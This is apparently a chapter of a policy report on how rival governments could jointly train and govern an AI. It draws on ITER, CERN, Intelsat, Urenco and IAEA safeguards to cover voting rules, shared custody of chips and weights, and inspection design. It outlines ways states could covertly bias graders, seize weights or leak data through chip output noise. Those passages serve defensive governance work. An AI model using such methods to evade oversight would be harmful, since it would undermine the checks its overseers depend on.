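ITER is also slow and expensive. In June 2024, its managers proposed a new schedule that put the first fusion experiments in 2035, using only deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen (Nuclear News, *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035*, 2024). The council wanted to examine the cost before it went further (Nuclear Engineering International, 2024), and it backed the general approach that November (ITER, 2024). The project now expects to start research in 2034 and to run the reactor on deuterium and tritium in 2039. For 2021 to 2027 alone, the European Union planned to contribute €5.61 billion (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Fusion energy*).

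Recent progress has been better. ITER (2025) reported that in 2024 and 2025 the project was somewhat ahead of schedule and had spent less than planned, and by November 2026 assembly was about six months early. All these claims are measured against the 2024 schedule, so they do not count time lost before it. The council also appoints an assessor every two years to review how the organisation is managed. Members of an AI project could usefully do the same, but a management review would not detect a biased grader.

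If ITER keeps to its schedule, research will begin 28 years after its members signed their treaty. Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months after its founders signed. Comsat bought the satellites from outside companies through competitive bidding, and a member's firms could expect contracts in proportion to its investment only if their price and quality were competitive. The comparison exaggerates Intelsat's advantage, because a fusion reactor is much harder to build than a satellite and Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed. Even so, rivals in a hurry would do better to contribute in cash.

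The main reason to avoid contributions in kind is that they could let one member bias the AI unnoticed, which matters more than any delay. Members could divide a training run as they divided the reactor, with one supplying chips, another the example answers and a third the graders. A misshapen steel section gets noticed because it does not fit, but biased example answers cause no such failure, because the software adjusts the weights to match them. A member that supplied the graders would have the best opportunity for capture, and a legitimate reason to work on them alone. Members could safely contribute buildings, electricity and cooling in kind, but mixed teams should choose the data and write the graders.

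Members can also contribute staff. ITER accepts seconded employees as payment in kind and spreads posts among its members roughly in line with what they contribute. Its treaty and CERN's convention both forbid staff to take instructions from any government. But ITER appoints staff for no more than five years at a time, and an engineer who expects to return to a ministry at home may act on its wishes without being told to. Such an engineer might favour a supplier from home when building a reactor, or adjust a reward when training an AI. Longer appointments and a ban on returning to government work for some years afterwards would reduce the temptation but make it harder to recruit.

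### Choosing a host

Choosing a site can delay a project even when the governments agree on everything else. By December 2003, the ITER negotiations were deadlocked over whether to build at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in Japan. The members did not settle on Cadarache until 28 June 2005, according to the European Commission, which negotiated for the European side.

As the host, Europe pays for nearly half of ITER's construction and has powers that the other members lack. The council cannot decide questions of safety or licensing without Europe's agreement. The organisation's legal immunities do not exempt it from French safety law, so it depends on the French nuclear regulator for its licences. ITER (2026) welcomed the regulator's decision to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which will save time and money. A less friendly regulator could have refused. The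 host of a training run could apply similar pressure by delaying a permit, reporting a safety problem or rationing electricity when the other members were about to vote against it, and it might be impossible to prove that the reason was political.

ITER's treaty does not let the host withdraw, and an AI charter could copy that rule. It would protect the members if the host tried to leave, but not if the host seized the machines. The project could also split its site between two countries, as CERN does. CERN began in Switzerland under a 1955 agreement and expanded across the border under a 1965 agreement with France, as a presentation by CERN (2017) explains. If a training run needed equipment on both sides of a border, neither host could finish it alone, but either could stop it. This arrangement would suit rivals who fear capture more than delay.

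### Who owns the results

CERN's convention bars the organisation from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. This openness largely replaces the inspectors used elsewhere. Members have no secret product to steal, because everyone receives the results. Physicists who distrust an analysis can examine it themselves, even if their countries do not belong to CERN. Because CERN does no weapons work, restricted access there is less alarming than it would be at an enrichment plant.

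The convention allows each member to withhold information it already has if sharing it would harm its security. This exception matters little in particle physics, but in a joint AI project a member could use it to avoid explaining where a batch of diplomatic documents came from, which the others would need to know.

The builders of a governing AI could not be as open as CERN. Publishing the weights would let anyone do what a thief could do with them, and publishing the training data would expose any confidential archives the members had contributed. Publication also would not show whether the model was loyal, because nobody can yet check a model's preferences the way a physicist can check a published measurement against nature.

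In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes a "CERN for AI" in which companies and countries would first build highly secure chips and data centres together, then agree on a safety plan, and only then pool their work on more capable models. He says the project can be open even though the weights must be secret. He wants everyone to know who can change the model's behaviour, and staff to be free to contradict their leaders quickly if the leaders make a false claim about it.

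Brundage acknowledges that the project might have to divide its technical secrets among separate groups of staff to limit the damage from a leak, and that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the result. Government security agencies would have to help protect the site, and they might then take it over or be widely believed to have done so. He is sure that the plan deserves serious thought, but not that it is right. MAGIC, the international monopoly with sealed compartments, would put secrecy ahead of outsiders' trust.

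Some joint projects share results among their members, a middle course between publication and secrecy. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data. ITER shares its intellectual property equally among its members and publishes scientific results after allowing time to protect any inventions. In a governing AI project, the members could have equal rights to the training records, while the organisation owned the model and no member held a usable copy.

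### Forethought's proposal

In January 2026, Forethought proposed a design that makes all these choices. Its "Intelsat for AGI" would build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, rather than an AI with formal public authority. Members would still have to worry about whom the model served, and the proposal's draft treaty suggests the model's written purposes should rule out loyalty to any single country or person.

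The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other governments and large companies could pay to join later. The proposal invites China to join on the same terms, assuming that Washington would not accept it as a founder. It leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely.

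The United States would own 52 per cent of the organisation and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Ten per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had agreed to stop training the most advanced models. Half of that would be divided equally among these countries and half in proportion to their populations. The organisation would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to raise money for successive training runs. Votes would follow ownership, except that companies could not vote.

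A simple majority of votes would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, including those on the AI's basic objectives, its deployment and any release of its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations outside the project without its approval, and to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. That threshold is a thousand times the one above which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training altogether. Countries that refused to stop unapproved training would lose all trade in AI. Those in good standing would receive limited access to the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

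The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the training, and would pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If it were technically possible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

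Forethought argues that the United States might accept because it would keep most of the control while sharing the cost. It expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The allies also have some leverage, because they could refuse to sell the machines that chipmakers depend on, or threaten to sell them to China.

The author presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The main worries are that a committee of governments would decide badly or slowly, that the project would concentrate too much power, and that nobody has run anything like it before. More governments would also mean more people who could leak its secrets. The author has since become more hesitant, having come to think it more likely that AI will improve itself fairly modestly and that ordinary commercial pressure will lead companies to solve alignment.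 According to a note to the proposal, the United States might reject shared shutdown switches, in which case each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

For rivals, the membership is a bigger problem than any of these. The plan restrains the United States within a group of its allies, and openly offers it a way to entrench its dominance. China would be buying a minority share in an organisation that its main rival could run alone on most questions. A rival could easily revive Molotov's 1946 complaint that the Baruch Plan would preserve an American monopoly.

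Using a contractor creates another weakness. Governments would vote on the objectives, but a company's employees would choose the examples, write the graders and operate the machines, probably in the country with 52 per cent of the votes. The proposal does not provide for the other members' staff to work alongside those employees.

The effect of the two-thirds rule depends on which shares count towards the total. Companies cannot vote, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent and the organisation counted only voting shares, the total would fall to 77. The American 52 would then be 67.5 per cent, slightly more than two thirds. The United States would also have more than two thirds on the first day, before anyone had bought any of those shares. The separate vote among founders would still stop it from acting alone, but the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that vote. If the organisation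 counted all 100 shares instead, the United States and the other founders together would have 67 per cent, and losing one typical ally would leave them short unless another country voted with them.

### Who could change the objective

In a hypothetical joint project with five members, A has 40 per cent of the votes, B has 25, C has 15, D has 12 and E has 8. A and B are the rivals whose disputes the AI will settle, and someone proposes changing the AI's objective.

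| Votes needed | Smallest groups that could make the change | Members that could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | A and B; A and C; A and D; B, C and D | None |
| Two thirds | A, B and C; A, B and D; A, B and E; A, C and D | A |
| All | All five members | Every member |

Under a simple majority, A needs only the support of C or D to rewrite the objective against B's wishes. B can do the same to A if it wins over both C and D. Each rival would court the smaller members, whose votes would become very valuable.

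The two-thirds rule protects only A. The votes of A, C and D come to 67 per cent, just enough to change the objective over B's objection. If a change needs a fraction *q* of the votes, a member can block it alone only if its share is greater than 1 − *q*, which is a third under the two-thirds rule. To protect B, the members would have to set the threshold above 75 per cent.

Adding a count of members, as Forethought does with its founders, would not keep B from being outvoted either. A two-thirds majority of five members is four, and A, C, D and E are four members with 75 per cent of the votes.

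Only unanimity, or a veto written into the charter for each rival, protects both A and B. But E, with 8 per cent, could then refuse to let the others correct an obvious mistake until they gave it something in return, and B could veto the correction of an error that favoured it. Members could reduce these risks by requiring unanimity for the original objective as well, and by letting a smaller group suspend the run while they argued. They would also have to define the objective broadly enough to include the graders and the choice of training data. Otherwise A could leave the written purposes unchanged and use its allies' votes to change the rewards by treating the change as a technical matter.

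Decisions about money and staffing do not need the same protection. A majority that overspends on cooling equipment does limited harm, and the members can correct the budget next year. If every such decision needed all five votes, the project might never finish training the AI.

### People outside the project

These rules protect members from one another but do not protect anyone else. If all five members agreed to train an AI that favoured them over a sixth country in every dispute about fishing grounds or migration, the proposal would pass under any rule in the table, and no member would have a reason to raise an alarm.

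Forethought's proposal admits that a founding group of nine wealthy countries is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give more than one country a say. The plan offers outsiders a share of the profits and a promise that no government will use the AI to violate another country's sovereignty or to persecute people within its own borders. But the draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, so a country that believed a member had broken this promise would depend on the votes of that member and its partners.

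Citizens of the member states might be no better protected. Their governments would cast the votes, and two governments that distrust each other could still agree on an AI that helped both stay in power. Outsiders and opposition parties would have more protection if they could appoint their own observers, with access to the same records as the members' staff. The members would have to grant that right in the original charter, while they still needed other countries' goodwill.

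## Holding the chips, code and weights in shared custody

A charter can give every member a vote on the AI's objectives, but a member that controls the machines can ignore the result. The members would therefore need to share custody of the training site during the run. Security would have to protect them from one another as well as from outsiders. No member should be able to alter the training or copy the weights alone, or seize the site and continue without the others.

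### Equipment that rivals can both trust

Suppose the members install a device that reports any change to the training code. The host fears that the device will also send the host's secrets abroad, while the visitors fear that the host has rigged it to report that nothing has changed. Arms-control specialists know this problem from nuclear warheads, because letting foreigners measure a warhead freely could reveal its design. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call the host's check for leaks "certification" and the visitor's check for truthful reporting "authentication". Either check is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to inspect the device in private, and whoever goes last could also alter it.

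Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 through the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted inspectors to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons while its properties were still secret, because converting it to an unclassified form first could take decades. The parties considered every possible method of measurement. Shea (2001), who ran the agency's office for the project, explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that each method could have revealed weapon secrets to an inspector who saw the raw data.

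They settled on an information barrier, a sealed enclosure that takes a secret measurement and reveals only a yes or no. Detectors record the neutrons and gamma rays coming from a closed container, and a computer calculates how much plutonium is inside. The inspector learns only whether the amount is above or below an agreed threshold, which is not secret. If the threshold were 2 kilograms, components containing 3 and 5 kilograms would give the same answer. A watchdog system disables the equipment if anyone opens it. The equipment was also to test for the presence of plutonium and for its isotopic composition, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* (2014), a seminar report from a Vienna research centre.

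The barrier protects the secret only if the threshold stays fixed. An inspector who chose a new threshold for each test could halve the range of possible values every time, and after twenty tests the range would be about a millionth of its original width. Members who put yes-or-no questions to a secret AI model would likewise need to agree in advance which questions to ask and how many.

The Trilateral Initiative never solved authentication. The host country had to manufacture the equipment and certify that it leaked no classified information, which ruled out the IAEA's usual ways of checking its own instruments. In 2001 Shea called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task, and VCDNP reports that he still described it as unresolved in 2014. Nobody had settled who would pay for the inspections. After 98 trilateral events in six years, new governments in Washington and Moscow declared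 the project a success and ended it, but they never negotiated the agreements needed to put it to use.

### Choosing devices at random

A later proposal from MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory would let each side inspect the device privately. The two sides design it together, and the host builds several copies and certifies them all. The visitors then pick one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home and examine as they please. Any others go into storage under both sides' seals. The host knows that every copy is safe to use but cannot predict which ones the visitors will take apart.

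In a hypothetical example, the host builds ten copies, and the visitors use one and dismantle three. If the host rigs one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that the visitors will use it. If the host rigs five, the chance that the visitors will use a rigged copy and dismantle only unrigged ones falls to about 6 per cent. The host's best choice is to rig two, which gives it about a 13 per cent chance of success and a 53 per cent chance of being caught.

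These figures hold only if dismantling a rigged device always exposes it and nobody swaps devices after the draw. MacArthur and colleagues admit that visitors would find it extremely difficult to track a device inside the host's building. They also warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities are not well understood. They assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, which rivals building a governing AI could not take for granted.

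### Chips, code and guards

Random selection would protect a training site less well, because nobody can fully inspect an advanced AI chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are optimistic that states could verify rules about training within a few years if they made a serious effort. But they know of no way to image a chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. If American companies supplied the chips, Chinese members could not rule out a hidden function that altered the training, and the US government would have the same fear about Chinese chips.

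Random checks are more likely to catch a saboteur who has to alter many chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and inspectors choose 100 at random for an examination that destroys the chip but always detects an alteration. They have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip if the sabotage requires 500 of them, but only a 1 per cent chance if it requires one.

Harack and colleagues suggest surrounding the AI chips with simpler electronics that both sides can inspect or manufacture together. This equipment would record or encrypt everything passing in or out, which would make it harder for a rigged chip to leak the weights. The chip could still hide stolen data in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where it would look like rounding noise. The enclosure also would not stop the chip from altering the training. Members could look for such changes by repeating some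 of the work on another supplier's chips, but small rounding differences between the chips might conceal them.

Code is easier to share because both sides can read it. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. But a program called a compiler has to turn the source code into instructions for the machines, and a member that did this alone could secretly add code the others had never seen. Each member should therefore compile the agreed source on its own computers, using the same version of the compiler. If the results matched exactly, the members could record a digital fingerprint of the program and set the machines to refuse any other. Comparing the results would expose a change that one member made while compiling, but not a flaw in the compiler itself.

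The guards should come from all the members and work in mixed pairs, so that nobody enters the machine hall alone. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors could detect tampering between inspections. The members would have to choose these instruments carefully, because some can leak secrets. Readings of a chip's power use taken a thousand times a second can reveal data even when the chip encrypts its work. Harack and colleagues think aggregated readings would not pose the same danger.

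### The mutually verified data centre

The Oxford Martin report combines many of these protections in what it calls a neutral mutually verified data centre. The rivals would build, maintain and secure it together. A third state or an international institution would have formal control, but nothing would normally enter or leave unless both rivals agreed.

The neutral site would mainly serve to check work done elsewhere. While a country trained a model in its own data centre, equipment there would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the content of the data without revealing it. The country would later send the encrypted data to the neutral site, where machines would confirm that it matched the commitments, run the rival's tests and release only the results. The rival could therefore test the model without seeing it or showing the country the test questions.

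Shared custody depends partly on confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that hides data even from the machine's operator and lets both sides confirm which code is running. The version on Nvidia's Hopper chips was not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, so both sides would still have to inspect and watch the hardware.

Rivals building a governing AI would need to train it at the centre, which is the more ambitious of the centre's uses. They could then test the model without taking it out of the building, and a member that had placed its chips there would lose them if it broke the agreement. Each rival could also supply an encryption key, and the equipment would encrypt every outgoing checkpoint with both keys. Neither could then read a copy without the other's consent, but either could withhold its key until the other answered its questions or gave way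 on something unrelated.

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a small number of important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that more robust systems covering more computing power would take one to three years of intense effort. These estimates are for verification systems in general, and they do not settle whether the neutral centre can be built, or how quickly. Construction of the centre could begin at once, but some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. Experts do not believe that any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. The members would be wise to run a small centre for testing models before they trusted a larger one with the governing AI.

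### Khan and Urenco

Locks and encryption do not stop people from leaving with what they have learned. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany found this out after they agreed in March 1969 to enrich uranium together (WISE, an anti-nuclear group). The Treaty of Almelo followed in 1970 (Bannink, *URENCO 1970‒2020*). Their company, Urenco, was a commercial success, with nearly 30 per cent of the world enrichment market by the end of 2012 (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

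Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led the development of Pakistan's atomic bomb, worked in the early 1970s at FDO in Amsterdam. FDO was the main subcontractor to the Dutch centrifuge programme, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a group that campaigns against the arms trade. A secret official report found that he had been able to copy the technology of the 4M, then a very advanced centrifuge, according to the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland. The version the government published was more cautious, stating that investigators could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken or passed on secret data. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence, but the verdict was later overturned, according to *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* in the Los Angeles Times.

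The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Libya's first centrifuges resembled Urenco's first model, and that the country later ordered parts for 10,000 machines based on a second-generation Urenco design. In 2004, Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

Urenco's partners may not have learned of the breach promptly. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975, said he heard that year that Khan was stealing secrets. Lubbers also said the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament, shows that a British MP asked in 1980 why the Dutch had not told Britain for four years. The prime minister did not confirm the delay, but replied that a confidential Dutch report had examined how much Dutch officials understood of what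 Khan was doing.

An AI project would have subcontractors too, perhaps to repair the network or write example answers. They should face the same checks as the members' staff, and the charter should require any member that discovers a leak to tell the others at once. Even then, custody would protect the weights better than know-how, because an engineer can remember how a grader works but can't memorise the weights of a large model.

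A centrifuge supplier can protect its designs through black-box supply, which means delivering sealed machines that the buyer may run but not open. The buyer can accept this because it can measure whether the uranium comes out enriched as promised. Members of an AI project would have no such test for a sealed component. MacArthur and colleagues would bar both sides from putting black boxes into shared equipment. An AI project should adopt the same rule, though it would probably have to exempt the AI chips.

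### The host's advantage

Any site will have a host government that controls the police and power lines around it. That government can decide which people and equipment reach the building and can monitor the signals that leave it. Foreign guards could defend the site as they defend an embassy, but Harack and colleagues warn that the host could still take it by force.

Cutting the power would stop the training run and could switch off the cameras and sensors while someone tampered with the machines, though it would not give the host a copy of the weights. The monitoring equipment should therefore have its own batteries. Harack and colleagues also describe hardware that answers coded signals every few seconds, so the other members would notice if it stopped responding. After a blackout, inspectors should check the machines again, and training should resume from a checkpoint whose fingerprint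 every member had already recorded.

Seizing the building is more dangerous because the host might continue the run alone. Encryption protects stored checkpoints, but chips must be able to use the weights during training, so police who arrived mid-run with skilled engineers might extract a working copy from the chips' memory. The visitors are too few and too far from home to do the same to the host.

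Moving the site to neutral ground would take this advantage away from the main rivals but give a third government the same powers over the building. That government might yield to pressure from whichever rival bought more of its exports or had troops nearby. Harack and colleagues argue that a neutral host would gain little power from a centre that only runs checks, especially if other countries had similar centres. A host of the training run itself would gain much more, because the unfinished AI would be on its soil. Some neutral countries might also lack the electricity for a large run.

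Splitting the training run between sites, as Forethought proposes for its own project, would stop any one host from seizing everything. Harack and colleagues assume that distant data centres could train a large model together with little loss of efficiency, but only to be pessimistic about how hard verification might be. If each site trains on different data, each holds a full copy of the weights, so a thief needs to enter only one. Giving each site only some of the weights would prevent a single theft from yielding a working model, but the sites would have to exchange results constantly, and a break in the connection would stop them all. Either way, the members would have more buildings to guard and more equipment to inspect.

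The rivals could also agree that each may disable the equipment if someone attacks the site. Harack and colleagues suggest letting either side wipe or even destroy every device that stores data. The mechanism would have to work before the police could reach the machines, and the host must not be able to block the signal that triggers it. But a member that disliked how the AI was turning out could destroy months of work and claim it had seen an attack. A false alarm could also destroy that work.

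Backups would reduce the training lost in a wipe. The members could store encrypted checkpoints in several countries and divide the key among themselves. For example, to divide the secret digit 7 between two members, a computer could give the first a random digit, say 4, and the second 3. The two digits add up to 7 (ignoring any tens), but neither member can learn anything about the 7 from one digit alone. Real schemes do this with much longer numbers, and some can rebuild the key from any two of three shares. Requiring every share would let one member block recovery forever, but requiring fewer would let some members resume the training without the rest.

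The best protection against capture is probably a neutral site that each main rival can wipe, with backups that can be unlocked only with both rivals' shares of the key. The rivals would have to accept that either could end the project at any time, and agree in advance what happens to the equipment when a member leaves. If no neutral country were suitable, they could split the weights between sites on their own territories.

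## Setting a detection goal and inspection rights

Shared custody makes tampering harder, but the members would still need inspectors to check for it and would have to agree how thorough the inspections should be. Otherwise a host and its rival could disagree about how many visits a year are enough. Members can settle this in advance by agreeing on a detection goal, which states the size of violation inspectors should find, how soon and with what probability. The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around goals of this kind.

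### From declaration to conclusion

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the usual kind for countries without nuclear weapons, a state first declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant. The IAEA explains in its 2022 safeguards glossary how it then checks whether the declaration is correct and complete.

Each plant keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. The operator records what arrives and leaves, takes stock at intervals, and compares the stock with the books:

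unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 450 kg and has 247 kg at the next stocktaking, 3 kg is unaccounted for. In a store of numbered fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. In a plant that handles liquids or powders, some discrepancy is normal because every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

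Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and on numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seal on a reactor core is unbroken, inspectors don't need to check the fuel inside until the operator next opens the core.

IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for a laboratory. They also have to allow for deception. An operator might replace missing fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day. To catch borrowing, the IAEA can inspect both plants at once.

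Analysts at headquarters combine the results with other information, including open sources and reports from third parties, and the IAEA publishes its conclusions every year. The agency offers credible assurance that a state is keeping its promises and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

### Significant quantities and time limits

The IAEA bases its detection goals on how much nuclear material a state would need for one bomb. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It also estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. As a worst case, it assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials and made all the non-nuclear parts.

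| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors should be able to detect a theft within roughly the time a state would need to convert the material for use in a weapon, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They therefore have to check plutonium metal much more often than spent fuel, which takes longer to convert.

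"Adequate inspection" can now be defined numerically. For a store of plutonium oxide, it might mean a 90 per cent chance of discovering within three weeks that 8 kg had gone missing. The IAEA's sampling plans commonly aim for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, and the agency adapts the frequency and intensity of its checks to each state.

### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds *N* canisters, the operator has secretly emptied *d* of them, and inspectors open *n* at random. The chance that they miss any particular empty canister is 1 − *n*/*N*. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all *d* would be (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Let β be the largest chance of missing them all that the members will accept. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's sampling rule:

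*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)), rounded up

The misses are not quite independent, because inspectors never open the same canister twice, but the approximation is close.

In a small example, a store has 100 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, the operator must empty four. If the members want a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1 and the rule gives 43.8, so the inspectors open 44. Their exact chance of missing all four is then 9.4 per cent. For a 50 per cent chance of detection they would need to open only 16, and for a 20 per cent chance, six.

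These numbers depend heavily on the significant quantity. If only one canister were emptied, inspectors would have to open 90 of the 100 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. The numbers also depend on the instruments. If an operator took 1 kg from each of eight canisters instead of emptying four, inspectors would need to open only 26, but they would have to distinguish a half-full canister from a full one.

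### The limit at Rokkasho

Random sampling is less useful at a reprocessing plant. Such a plant dissolves spent reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium, so much of the material is liquid in tanks and pipes. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) calls the plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan the largest challenge the IAEA had faced. A Greenpeace press release, *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), put its capacity at up to eight tonnes of plutonium a year, while WISE International gives about nine. Both figures are for full operation, and the plant's start-up had been delayed 19 times by 2013.

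For this type of plant, the IAEA expects the operator's material balance to have a measurement error of about 1 per cent (one standard deviation), which is 80 kg on 8,000 kg. Even if nobody stole anything, the amount unaccounted for would differ from zero by more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 131.6 kg. A theft raises the expected discrepancy by the amount stolen. To cross the threshold 95 per cent of the time, the expected discrepancy must be another 1.645 standard deviations above it:

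(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. A thief who took one significant quantity, 8 kg, would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than an honest operator. The slide presentation Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) gives the IAEA's false-alarm rate as 5 per cent, but the IAEA's current glossary gives 1 per cent as an example. At 1 per cent, the loss would have to reach about 318 kg to have the same chance of being detected.

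Stationing inspectors at the plant does not remove this limit. At a much smaller reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors were on duty or on call day and night. The IAEA learned there that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so nobody was measuring the particles of undissolved fuel. Inspectors on site can notice a practice like that, but they cannot know how much plutonium a tank holds more precisely than their instruments can measure it. Karlsruhe was easier to safeguard partly because it produced only about 300 kg a year. The same 1 per cent error there would be 3 kg, and the detectable loss about 10 kg.

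Operators can also check the material balance more often. If the 1 per cent error applied to each month's 667 kg at Rokkasho, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. But with 12 independent tests a year, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a plant with no losses would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Someone could also still steal 8 kg over a year by taking less than a kilogram a month.

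The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded* describes a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. Greenpeace similarly warned in 2002 that someone could remove tens of kilograms of plutonium a year from Rokkasho undetected.

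### What seals, cameras and design checks add

A thief would have to get the plutonium out of the building as well as evade the accounting. Cameras can monitor the doors, and seals can protect the containers. Inspectors can also compare the finished plant with the drawings the state supplied, and an extra pipe out of a plutonium tank would look suspicious. They keep the right to make these comparisons until the plant is decommissioned.

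Inspectors also benefit from measurements that do not depend on the operator. At the first reprocessing plant they inspected, West Valley in New York in 1969, they mostly watched the operator take readings and wrote down the results. The IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

These measures add ways to catch a thief, but they do not reduce the 80 kg error. It is also hard to say how likely they are to work, because an unbroken seal shows only that nobody opened that container, and a camera covers only the routes that somebody thought to watch.

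One lesson that Ehinger and Johnson draw from nuclear safeguards would apply directly to a training site. Operators once did not have to submit a nuclear plant's design until six months before it opened, so the IAEA had to fit its equipment into a finished building. States must now send preliminary information as soon as they decide to build. Members of an AI project should likewise bring in inspectors before anyone orders the chips or writes the logging software.

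The other lesson is that digital records can be easier to falsify than paper ones. At Karlsruhe, pens drew the readings from 25 tanks on paper strips, and inspectors could see at a glance what the plant was doing. Falsifying the strips would have meant coordinating many instruments by hand. In more modern plants, inspectors had to search digital databases instead. The records of a training run will also be digital, and a host could use one program to generate a consistent set of false ones. The members should therefore keep separate records from several sources, such as the chips, the network and the electricity supply, on equipment that different members control.

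### Where inspectors may go

Inspectors can meet a detection goal only if they can reach what they need to check. Under a comprehensive agreement, IAEA inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant and see only specified records. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week for others, though they may make some visits unannounced. The agreement also caps routine inspection of a reactor at 50 person-days a year. For a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is at least 450.

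If the state's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection of other places, but it must first consult the state. These rules suited a system that concentrated on declared plants but worked less well against a state that built an undeclared one, as inspectors discovered in Iraq.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its comprehensive agreement. The state must then report more, including its uranium mines and exports of certain equipment. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to a wider range of places to look for undeclared material and resolve questions about the state's reports. They must give 24 hours' written notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They may take environmental samples, which can carry traces of nuclear work. The protocol does not let them check everything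 routinely. If a state cannot provide access to certain places, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

A state can also ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build a bomb, but it may not use this to stop inspectors from doing the work that credible assurance requires. Under a similar compromise at enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times and under arrangements that protect the technology.

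The state can also refuse individual inspectors, whom the IAEA proposes to it after the agency's board has approved them. Nuclear Policy 101 describes inspectors as approved by the inspected. A government may have good reason to suspect an inspector of spying, but it could also reject the people most likely to find violations.

A governing AI project should borrow more from the Additional Protocol than from the older agreement. The important places in a training run can change in a week, as staff move from collecting text to writing graders, so a list of strategic points fixed at the start would soon be out of date. Inspectors should be able to follow the work wherever it goes, including to contractors. A host could cover a trade secret shown on a screen if it offered another way to answer the inspectors' question before the run moved on.

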